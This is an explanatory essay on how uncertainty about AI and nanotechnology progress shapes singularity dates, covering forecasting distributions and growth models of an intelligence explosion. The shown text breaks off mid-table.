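# How uncertainty about the pace of AI and nanotechnology affects singularity dates

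## What a singularity date claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. In most accounts, machines more intelligent than people drive the change. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function is undefined, often because its value approaches infinity, and from physics, where it means the centre of a black hole. The mathematician John von Neumann applied it to technology in the 1950s. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author who works at Google, predicted the best-known date, 2045.

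Kurzweil's singularity date is a forecast about how quickly both AI and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) will improve. Other writers use "singularity" for events that require only one of these technologies, so a reader has to know which event a date refers to before judging whether the date is early or late.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism behind most later accounts of the singularity. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good expected that once such machines existed, they would design all the later ones. He called the result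 an "intelligence explosion", a term that now means a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that years of progress happen within months. His forecast attached a probability to a deadline instead of naming a year. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his forecast but doesn't quite refute it, because he had left room for that outcome.

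Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, shifted the emphasis from the machine to what people can know about the world after it. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) compares the change to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, but people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such experiments at far higher speeds would leave people about as far behind as people have left the animals, and at that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded". He saw four ways to get there: a computer that is awake and superhumanly intelligent, a large network that wakes up together with its users, a very close link between computers and their users, or biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human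 intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a range he based mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

Kurzweil defines the singularity differently in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), as a merger in which people extend their brains with layers of artificial neurons that run on remote computers ("in the cloud"), and their intelligence grows millions of times over. He uses the word as a metaphor for how hard such a shift is to comprehend today, and he does not expect any rate of change to become infinite. He also gives less weight than Vinge to the limit of prediction. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that people can already make meaningful statements about life after the singularity, and he then made many.

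Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2007 that these definitions conflict. On his reading, Kurzweil extends present trends past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, while Good's account implies that the trends should turn sharply upward at that point, and Vinge's implies that nobody can extend them past it. The conflict affects dates considerably, because AI alone could bring about the event Good or Vinge describes, but not the one Kurzweil describes.

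In a looser usage, any technology that transforms society radically enough counts as a singularity. Molecular nanotechnology, the manufacture of products with every atom in a designed place, would then qualify even if machines never became smarter than people. Vinge rejected this usage in advance. He wrote that without superhuman minds, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed, and he did not count that as the singularity.

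### Why 2045 comes sixteen years after 2029

Kurzweil gives two dates, for different events. The first is 2029, for human-level AI. In a 1999 book he predicted that by then a machine would pass the Turing test, in which human judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. He uses a demanding version of the test, with rules he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor agreed on for a bet. He points out that a machine would have to hide its strengths to pass, because instant answers to hard mathematics would give it away, and he concludes that AI at this level would already be far beyond the best humans in most fields. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which is critical of his reasoning, quotes a broader version of the 2029 claim, in which he expects an AI that can do everything any human being can do. That is harder than conversing by text, since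 it could include physical work.

The second date, 2045, is for the merger. When an interviewer for la Repubblica's *Today everyone talks about AI* (2024) asked Kurzweil why he had never updated the two dates, he answered that biotechnology and nanotechnology have to mature in between. Present brain–computer interfaces carry too little information per second. He expects nanobots to solve this in the 2030s by linking the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles abstract thought, to additional digital neurons in the cloud. These robots would be small enough to travel through the bloodstream and interact with individual neurons. Intelligence could then grow without being limited by the skull.

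So the 2045 date depends on human-level AI, then working nanobots, and then enough years of growth in the digital part of the mind, and a delay in any of the three could move it. If AI arrived on time in 2029 but nanobots were not expected until 2070, Good's intelligence explosion might happen long before Kurzweil's singularity, unless the new AI found a faster way to build nanobots or another way to connect brains to computers. Kurzweil also had different grounds for expecting nanobots than for expecting AI. He observed in 2001 that the working parts of electronic and mechanical devices were shrinking by a factor of about 5.6 in each dimension per decade. He used that trend and the falling cost of computing to project usable nanobots by around 2030. Laboratory evidence is needed to judge whether anyone can build such a device.

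Kurzweil has kept his predictions of 2029 for the Turing test and 2045 for the singularity. He told the radio programme Science Friday that AI would probably pass the test before 2029, but that he was "sticking with" 2045. In his view, passing the test sooner would not make the singularity come sooner.

### The law of accelerating returns

Both dates rest on a generalisation that Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil argues that engineers use the tools of one stage to build the next, as when computers help to design computers, so better tools shorten the wait for even better ones. In his account, progress therefore grows exponentially, which means that it multiplies by a constant factor in each period instead of adding a constant amount. The natural measure of such growth is the doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double at its present rate. Investment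 adds further feedback, because people put more money into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and this raises the growth rate itself.

Progress in any particular method follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat as it nears a physical limit. Kurzweil argues that a new method takes over when the old one flattens, so that a chain of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential. His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculating machines, from the mechanical devices of the 1890 United States census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Computing speed per dollar kept rising across these five technologies, doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

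From this he drew a much wider claim, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would then bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The total is 20,460 years if the first decade runs at twice that rate, the second at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth. The first 100 years' worth of progress would take 25 calendar years.

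Computing has a long record of exponential growth, and that growth has continued. Kurzweil reports that a dollar in the early 2020s bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in about eighteen years, or one every sixteen months, a figure he also gives. In 2001 he had put the doubling time at about a year and expected it to keep shrinking. By his own numbers, then, growth remained exponential but did not accelerate as he had expected.

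Past handovers between S-curves don't guarantee that the next method will be ready when progress with the old one flattens. The chart measures the price of calculation, which is not what the dates predict. Kurzweil accepted that hardware as powerful as a brain is necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI, and he expected the software to come largely from scanning the brain and copying its methods. "Overall technical progress", which supposedly doubles each decade, has no agreed unit.

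### Fast and slow takeoff

Researchers use "takeoff" for the period between AI that matches people at AI research and AI that far surpasses them. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or decades.

Fast takeoff assumes that each improvement in AI speeds up the next by more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. It also assumes that no slow step outside this cycle, such as building chip factories or waiting for experiments to finish, sets the pace. Vinge had a fast takeoff in mind. He expected it to surprise even the researchers involved, and he asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" later. One argument for speed is that machines can copy what they learn. Kurzweil noted that a computer can pass a skill to any number of others at once, whereas a person who learns French cannot download it to a friend. He imagined scientists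 a million times more intelligent than today's, working a million times faster, who would make a century of progress in an hour.

Yet Kurzweil's own dates describe a slow takeoff, with sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity. AI would do a growing share of research, and each generation of systems might arrive somewhat sooner than the last, but people would have years to notice, argue, regulate and adapt. Even afterwards, it might be impossible to date the singularity to a particular day. Some people think a slow takeoff is happening now. In July 2026 ABC News ran the headline *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*. That November, *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) described a wider belief among Silicon Valley's leaders that AI now drives change faster than people can keep up with.

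If takeoff is fast, the singularity comes soon after human-level AI, so a forecast of one is nearly a forecast of the other. But if takeoff is slow, a forecaster could be exactly right about the date of human-level AI and still be decades off about the singularity.

### How to read a date

A careful forecaster usually has a date distribution in mind rather than a single year. The distribution spreads probability over possible arrival dates and includes some probability that the event never happens. The median is only the midpoint of this distribution, the date by which she gives the event a 50% chance of having happened.

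Suppose a forecaster gives the singularity a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2035 and 75% by the end of 2050, with the remaining 25% for later or never. Her median is 2035, though she may give that particular year only about a 4% chance. An arrival in 2031 would fall well within her range, but it would prove wrong someone who had simply announced "it will happen in 2035".

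If 2035 ends without a singularity, his forecast is false but hers is not. She has to drop the half of her probability that covered the years through 2035 and scale up the rest to total 100%. If she learns nothing else and keeps the same assumptions, her median moves from 2035 to 2050, the year by which she had originally given a singularity a 75% chance.

Two forecasters can give the same median date for the singularity and still hold very different beliefs. One might give a 10% chance by 2033, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2037, while the other spreads the probability over a much wider range of years. The headline year would be 2035 for both, but only the first forecaster would have reason to be very surprised if the singularity had not happened by the end of 2040.

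Many forecasts are also conditional on a stated assumption. One example is "a 50% chance by 2035 if nobody deliberately slows development." Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of a deliberate slowdown at 30%, and the chance of the event arriving by 2035 in that case at only 20%. Her overall probability is then 41%, so her unconditional median is later than 2035. Vinge thought this correction hardly necessary. He argued that every advance in automation is so valuable that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. A reader who thinks governments could enforce a slowdown would move Vinge's range later.

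### Where the uncertainty enters

Any singularity date depends on uncertain judgments about which event counts as the singularity, how much progress that event still requires, and how fast that progress is happening.

The choice of event alone can move a date by decades. The singularity has already arrived by Altman's definition and is nineteen years away by Kurzweil's, but the two men could still agree about the speed of AI. Kurzweil's own threshold has also varied. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as expecting a billionfold gain in intelligence by 2045, while Kurzweil in 2024 wrote of many millions. Going from one million to one billion takes ten doublings. If intelligence grew only as fast as computing gets cheaper, at one doubling every sixteen months, those ten doublings would take about thirteen years.

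A singularity date depends on both how far the technology has to go and how fast it improves, as an old disagreement about hardware shows. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, so the gap might be as much as a factor of ten billion. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, and a factor of ten billion is about 33. Counting from 1992, machines would catch up in 2002 or 2025 if their power doubled every year, and in 2012 or 2058 if it doubled every two years.

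Kurzweil thought errors in estimating the computing power needed to match the brain mattered little, because exponential growth soon makes up for them. He estimated that a hundredfold error would shift the date by about six years. This holds if computing power doubles about once a year, but if it doubles every two years, the same error shifts the date by about thirteen. These figures cover only hardware, where engineers can count the doublings. It is much harder to measure how far we are from the missing software, or from a nanobot that works inside a living brain.

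## Mathematical models: how an uncertain rate becomes an uncertain date

If a quantity grows at a steady exponential rate towards a known threshold, the waiting time is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the doubling time. Suppose some measure of AI has to improve about a thousandfold, which is ten doublings. These take 3.6 years at 4.3 months each, 5.8 years at 7 months and 10 years at 12 months. Published doubling times for AI differ by more than a factor of two, depending on what researchers measure and over which years, so people who agree on the threshold can still predict dates that are years apart.

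### Why even-handed doubt gives a lopsided range

Suppose a forecaster considers one, two and three doublings a year equally likely. Her average rate is two a year, and at that rate ten doublings take 5 years. But the three possible waits are 10, 5 and 3.3 years, which average 6.1 years, because slowing from two doublings a year to one adds 5 years while speeding up from two to three saves only 1.7. If she also considered half a doubling a year possible, her longest wait would be 20 years. The wait grows without limit as the rate approaches zero, but it can't fall below zero however high the rate.

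The median doesn't move in this example, because the middle rate still gives the middle wait of 5 years. The skew raises the mean wait and lengthens the late side of the range. That is one reason to ask forecasters for medians and ranges instead of an "expected" date.

The skew also depends on how she spreads her uncertainty. If she considers doubling times of 4, 6 and 8 months equally likely, the waits are 40, 60 and 80 months, with no skew. If she instead considers one, two and four doublings a year equally likely, so that her rate of two could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the waits are 10, 5 and 2.5 years, with a mean of 5.8. She can't tell from the mathematics alone which kind of uncertainty is appropriate.

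Uncertainty about the threshold, as in the 1992 disagreement over the brain's computing power, widens the range further. If 7 to 13 doublings remain, at a rate of one to three a year, the threshold is 2.3 to 13 years away.

### How forecast errors grow with distance

The models so far assume that the rate of progress is unknown but constant, but real rates also vary from year to year. Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured how much this variation matters in *How predictable is technological progress?*. They used the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many industrial chemicals. The costs tended to fall exponentially, but at very different rates.

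The usual way to fit such a trend is to draw a straight line through the logarithm of the cost and treat each year's deviation as temporary noise. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift, in which each year's log cost equals the previous year's plus an average change and a random shock. Each shock carries over into later years, so a technology that loses a year's progress doesn't automatically return to the old line.

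A forecast from this model can go wrong because future shocks accumulate, and also because the forecaster estimated the average change from a limited record. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, the mean squared error grows roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the misjudged trend. With a record of five yearly changes, the two terms are equal for a forecast five years ahead. At twenty years ahead, the shocks contribute 20 and the misjudged trend 80, and the typical error is about nine times that of a one-year forecast. With a longer record of 33 yearly changes, the twenty-year error is between five and six times the one-year error.

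To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts as if from past dates, each based on five yearly changes and reaching up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with distance much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The formula matched the errors well once they allowed shocks in neighbouring years to resemble each other. Beyond about eleven years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few of the technologies had records long enough to test this. Technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically. On Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, a typical yearly shock for a fast-improving technology equals about three-quarters of an average year's progress.

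Their solar example shows how this affects a date. The price of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year, and they imagined a rival technology that cost a third as much in 2013 and on average got no cheaper. The trend lines cross after about eleven years. If the rival's price stays constant, their formula gives solar about a 10% chance of being cheaper after 5 years, 50% after 11, 78% after 20 and 89% after 30. Even in this favourable case, with 33 years of data, an agreed unit and a known target, the range runs from 5 years to about 30.

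The method works less well for singularity dates. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, so their error rates apply to technologies already known to be improving. A technology that nobody has built yet, such as Kurzweil's nanobots, has no record from which to estimate the trend or the shocks. Extrapolating with Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production rises, doesn't add much of a check either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law did only slightly better than the time trend and that the two methods usually erred in the same direction.

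### When progress speeds itself up

An intelligence explosion would break the assumption of a steady average rate. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, model this case with an equation from the economics of innovation. Their co-authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, E for the amount of effective research labour, and dA/dt for the speed at which A improves. Then

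dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly extra research labour speeds up progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves. While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software means more or better automated researchers, and Chan and colleagues assume that E rises in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation gives

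dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β

and c is a constant. The growth rate, meaning the speed of improvement relative to the present level, is then cA^ε. If ε (epsilon) is positive, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If ε is zero, growth stays exponential, and if ε is negative, the growth rate falls.

Researchers usually state the same condition using the returns ratio, r = λ/β, where λ is how strongly added research effort raises progress and β is how fast ideas get harder to find. Since ε = β(r − 1), ε is positive exactly when r is above 1.

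Chan and colleagues average estimates from three branches of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so ε is 0.39. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements alone now take to double training efficiency. The next three doublings take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. Because the intervals shrink by a constant factor, even infinitely many doublings would take only 19 months in total.

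The continuous equation has an exact solution. If A₀ is the present level of A and g the present growth rate, then

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − εgt)^(1/ε)

Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. The denominator reaches zero, and A reaches infinity, at t = 1/(εg), the blow-up date. A doubling time of 4.5 months corresponds to g = ln 2/4.5, or 0.154 per month, and with ε = 0.39 the blow-up comes after 16.7 months. This is a little earlier than 19 months because growth in the continuous version already speeds up during the first doubling, which takes 3.9 months instead of 4.5.

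The date depends heavily on ε. With the same g, the blow-up comes after 8 months if ε is 0.8 and after 65 months if it is 0.1. If ε is zero or below, there is no blow-up. Halving g, the present growth rate, doubles the wait.

Knowing r alone doesn't determine the date. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. The economic theory behind the equation normally limits λ to at most 1, because it assumes that researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, β has to be about 0.72, and the blow-up comes after 23 months instead of 16.7. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, ε falls just below zero and there is no blow-up.

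### What a blow-up date means

A blow-up date marks where an equation stops describing the world. Chan and colleagues point out that people or machines have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware can only run so fast, so infinite progress in finite time is impossible. They also expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as AI approaches physical limits. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted the same kind of curve, a hyperbola, to world population and got a blow-up date of 13 November 2026. A hyperbola can still describe growth well for a while, just as an exponential can describe the early part of an S-curve well.

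If the equation did hold over a wide range, the exact threshold would hardly affect the date. With ε = 0.39 and g = 0.154, a thousandfold gain takes 15.5 months and a millionfold gain takes 16.6. Going from a millionfold to a billionfold gain takes about two more days, compared with about thirteen years at the pace at which computing gets cheaper. So two people who disagree about how much improvement a singularity requires could disagree about its date by more than a decade under steady growth, but by less than a week under hyperbolic growth.

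The blow-up date is still uncertain, however, because ε, how long the equation remains valid, and the starting date are all uncertain. The 16.7 months begin only when AI has fully automated AI research, so a forecaster who is wrong by five years about when that will happen will also be wrong by five years about the blow-up date.

The pace at the start is also debatable. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Companies now employ thousands, so the increase might shorten the first doubling to well below 4.5 months. But their equation leaves out limits on data and on computing power for experiments, either of which could lengthen the doubling.

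It is also unclear what A should measure. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers, so it makes sense for E to rise in proportion to A. But the estimates of λ and β come from the efficiency of training, which may not increase the research workforce in the same proportion. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that models of this kind describe an "efficiency explosion" of more and cheaper researchers, who need not become more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two effects, defining capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do and efficiency as how much research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks.

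While people still do part of the research, self-sustaining acceleration requires more than r > 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) multiplies the return to research by how strongly better software raises AI's capabilities and by how strongly better capabilities raise research effort. Progress accelerates without outside help only if the product exceeds 1. A rough calculation in the paper suggests that present AI hasn't reached that point.

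### Adding chance to the model

The equation treats progress as smooth, but research advances in steps, at unpredictable times. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, rebuilt Chan and colleagues' model around such steps. Each improvement raises A by a fixed percentage. The wait for the next one is random, but on average it gets shorter as A rises, at the rate the original equation implies.

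In this version, chance affects only when the blow-up happens. The blow-up is certain if r is above 1 and never comes if r is 1 or less. How predictable the date is depends largely on the size of the steps. The table shows the results for ε = 0.39 and the same present growth rate, in months from full automation.

| Size of each improvement | Mean time to blow-up | 5–95% range | Chance within a year |
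|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost none |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

With improvements of 1%, each doubling takes about seventy steps, so short and long waits mostly cancel out. If progress comes in doublings, the date depends heavily on the first few. The first wait averages 4.5 months and could easily last 10, and later steps can't make up much time because their waits are short anyway. With tenfold jumps, the first wait alone averages 15 months. Large jumps make both early and late arrivals more likely, which is why the chance of a blow-up within a year rises even though the mean date gets later.

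All four rows use the same ε and the same growth rate, so two forecasters could agree about both and still disagree about whether a blow-up after 30 months would be surprising. No measured quantity corresponds to the size of an "improvement". A research paper, a new model and a small change in a training program could each count as one, and grouping small steps into larger ones changes the statistics. Li and colleagues say their figures illustrate the theorems and are not forecasts. They keep ε constant and leave out limits on computing power and data.

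Their finding that chance can't prevent the blow-up also depends on the assumption that every improvement is positive. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) instead lets AI growth deviate randomly from its trend. In that model, high enough volatility may prevent a blow-up.

### Why the date doesn't become relatively clearer

In the model of Li and colleagues, the range of possible dates narrows as the event approaches, but it stays just as wide relative to the average time remaining. After each improvement, the rest of the process is a copy of the whole process with every wait shortened by the same factor. The range of possible remaining times and their average therefore both shrink by that factor.

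If progress comes in doublings, the expected time until the blow-up is always about 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 5–95% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. That range is 2.1 to 7.1 months when the next doubling should take about a month, and 2.1 to 7.1 weeks when it should take about a week. It applies even to an observer who knows ε and the growth rate exactly, because the remaining uncertainty is about how long future doublings will take. An observer who doesn't know ε could learn more about it along the way.

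For anyone who has to prepare, the current doubling time is therefore a better guide than a calendar date. Li and colleagues calculate when a government or company would have to begin a twelve-month response to have a 95% chance of finishing in time. If each improvement is the size of a doubling, it would have to begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. Their calculation starts when AI research is fully automated, with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, so on these numbers the response would have to begin before full automation.

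### When the average wait is infinite

So far ε has been a known number, but the evidence allows a wide range of values for r, some below 1. Since the wait until the blow-up is 1/(εg), halving ε doubles the wait, and the wait grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

Li and colleagues show that this makes the average waiting time infinite, even if we consider only the cases in which a blow-up is certain to happen. The result holds if a forecaster's probability density for ε does not shrink to zero as ε approaches zero from above. For long waits, the chance of exceeding a given length then roughly halves when that length doubles. In their example, the chance of waiting more than 10 years is about 7%, more than 20 years about 3.6%, and more than 40 years about 1.8%. Waits of 20 to 40 years are about half as likely as waits of 10 to 20 years but twice as long, so they add about the same amount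 to the average. Each later doubling adds about that amount again, so the total grows without limit.

The example uses a distribution for r with a 90% interval of about 0.73 to 2.09, matching the interval reported for one branch of AI research. This gives a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median time from full automation to blow-up is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance that it takes more than five years. Including the 26% chance that no blow-up ever comes raises the overall median to about 27 months.

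The average is infinite because a few extremely slow cases dominate it, not because the event is probably far off. Anyone who reports a mean date has left those cases out. Medians and percentiles remain meaningful, but they are only as reliable as the assumed spread of r, which Li and colleagues don't vouch for.

### Delays in the feedback loop

In Chan and colleagues' equation, an improvement immediately makes the research workforce more productive. In practice, companies first have to train, test and deploy a new model, and large training runs can take three months or more.

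Li and colleagues add a fixed delay, so that today's research labour depends on the software of, say, three months ago. A delay of any length removes the blow-up, however large r is. During any three-month period, research labour depends only on software that already existed when the period began. That software is finite, so the progress made in that period is finite too. The same holds for each period that follows, so software remains finite at every future date.

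Growth is still extremely fast. With r at 1.386 and a three-month delay, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If the software has improved about a thousandfold (ten doublings) by some point, it will have improved about a millionfold (twenty doublings) 6.4 months later and about a trillionfold (forty doublings) 6.4 months after that.

The delay also postpones ordinary thresholds. With the same ε and starting growth rate as before, a numerical solution of the delayed equation reaches a thousandfold gain in about 33 months, compared with 15.5 months without the delay. A three-month lag postpones the threshold by about a year and a half because it applies again each time the software feeds back into research. The result depends on where Li and colleagues place the delay. If some improvements took effect instantly, for example because AI rewrote the tools it was already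 using, their proof would no longer apply.

Ord reaches a similar conclusion by breaking progress into rounds and asking how long each one takes. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers speed up the computers they run on. The first doubling in speed takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord proves that a blow-up requires the time per round to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If no round can take less than, say, a week, a blow-up is impossible, even if each round brings a far larger gain than the one before.

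He thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some loops already take only seconds, as when an AI system rewrites the program that controls it, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better training methods take months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. He finds it plausible that growth will start out exponential at a human pace, accelerate while automation shortens each round, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and then level off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise treats the delay as one of the quantities that determine the speed of the feedback, along with the gain from better AI and the growing difficulty of further progress.

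Some kinds of growth are faster than exponential but never reach infinity. Ord notes that Kurzweil favoured an equation of this type in 2003 because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. This does not make rapid change less likely in the near term. Ord points out that if automation only made AI research ten times as fast, it would deliver a decade of progress every year.

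### How soon an observer could tell

Since the models give such different dates, it would help to know early which one applies. Li and colleagues calculate how long it would take to find out under ideal conditions. They assume an observer who sees every improvement and exactly when it arrives, and who knows the starting rate and how strongly progress would accelerate if it did. She decides once whether growth is steady or accelerating, and accepts a 5% chance of error either way.

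If each improvement is 1%, she needs to see 130 of them. Under acceleration this takes about 6.6 months on average, and the blow-up is then 9.4 to 10.8 months away. If each improvement is a doubling, she needs only nine, but they take 17.3 months on average and leave 0.9 to 2.8 months before the blow-up. A real observer would need longer, because she sees new models, papers and company reports instead of a complete list of improvements, and she has to estimate the starting rate from the same data.

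Detecting acceleration still wouldn't show that a blow-up was coming. If an AI measure grew by 10% one month and 20% the next, and the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would grow faster than exponentially but would not reach infinity at any finite date. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can't show whether a blow-up is coming without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, because a blow-up depends on what happens at levels of AI that nobody has yet observed. He recommends tracking how long each round of improvement takes and how far companies can shorten it.

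## Arguments and data for slower progress

An intelligence explosion continues only while the returns ratio r stays above 1 and the rounds of improvement keep getting shorter. Neither is certain, and people may also take longer than expected to automate AI research. Reasons to expect slower progress can therefore change a forecast in different ways. Slower progress by human researchers would delay human-level AI and everything after it. A shortage that starts to matter only once AI does the research would lengthen the takeoff, but human-level AI might still arrive when forecast. Only a permanent ban, or a limit on technology below the level anyone would call a singularity, would rule one out altogether.

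*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, lists seven obstacles that could slow progress from AGI to ASI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI at human level, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) means AI more capable than large organisations of people. Training data may run out, costs may grow too fast, and today's neural networks may be the wrong design. Research may get harder, AI may be unable to form new concepts, and nobody may know how to evaluate superhuman systems. People may also slow the work on purpose. The paper suggests a way around each obstacle and leaves open how much each will slow progress.

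### Ideas get harder to find

The best data on the difficulty of research come from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) expresses the growth rate of a technology as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. If productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing exponentially forever.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity falls almost everywhere. Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That pace held for nearly half a century, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. It fell by about 5% a year in research on crop yields, and at a similar rate in research on reducing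 deaths from cancer and heart disease. Bloom and colleagues also examined the United States economy as a whole, because new fields might make up for the decline in old ones. Research effort there had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". Chips went through about 25 doublings after the early 1970s, which made them some 32 million times as dense. The next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first one did, so needing a few dozen times as many researchers to achieve it seems modest. This is a fair point about what researchers achieve, but singularity forecasts extrapolate doublings, so their dates depend on how much research each doubling takes.

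While people still do the research, human-level AI will be delayed as the research gets harder, unless the workforce keeps growing. Leading AI companies have recently doubled or tripled their staff each year. Even if it only doubled its staff each year, a company with 5,000 employees would need about five million after ten years.

AI could remove this limit, because a company can copy an AI researcher. Genewein and colleagues argue that a company could increase its number of automated researchers 18-fold within hours by moving chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that pace, the same budget would pay for 18 times as many automated researchers after about fifteen months.

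However, an 18-fold increase in research labour lasted about four decades in chips and would run out much sooner in AI. With the values of λ and β that Chan and colleagues use, a company that wants software efficiency to keep doubling every 4.5 months needs about 65% more research labour for each doubling, so it would use up an 18-fold increase in 26 months. But once AI does all the research, each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the automated workforce. This 100% increase exceeds the 65% required, which is equivalent to the condition r > 1.

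The growing difficulty of finding ideas is thus already part of r, through β. A forecaster who lowers r because ideas get harder to find, and then adds a delay for the same reason, counts that difficulty twice. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that the feedback is probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The data from chips and crops can't settle whether it is, since AI research has its own β.

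### Whether AI researchers can make up for scarce chips

Estimates of r for AI research are rough. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates research effort by counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Its central estimates of r are above 1 in all three fields, but all have wide margins of error. Counting papers also misses ideas that cross between fields. Language models, for example, rely on a design feature first developed for computer vision.

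Their second method uses growth rates at OpenAI after late 2022. Each year, spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold, staff grew about 2.3-fold, and software efficiency tripled. If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, r is about 0.96. The true value may be higher, because the calculation leaves out academic research, where staff and computing probably grew more slowly.

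A value of r above 1 still may not be enough. AI research takes experiments as well as thought, and experiments need chips. If a company automates the thinking without adding chips, a growing number of researchers must share the same computers. Ho and Whitfill show that if researchers can partly make up for missing chips, as described by a standard economic formula called the Cobb–Douglas function, then r multiplied by labour's share of research spending must exceed 1. That share is about one-third, so r would have to exceed 3, and all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates are lower. Multiplying by labour's share would reduce the range that Li and colleagues used for r from 0.73–2.09 to 0.24–0.70.

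The Cobb–Douglas function is only one possibility. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies respond by using about σ% more computing per employee. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what a software-driven explosion requires when the number of chips is fixed:

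| Elasticity of substitution | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 (labour can replace computing) | r above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | r × labour's share above 1 |
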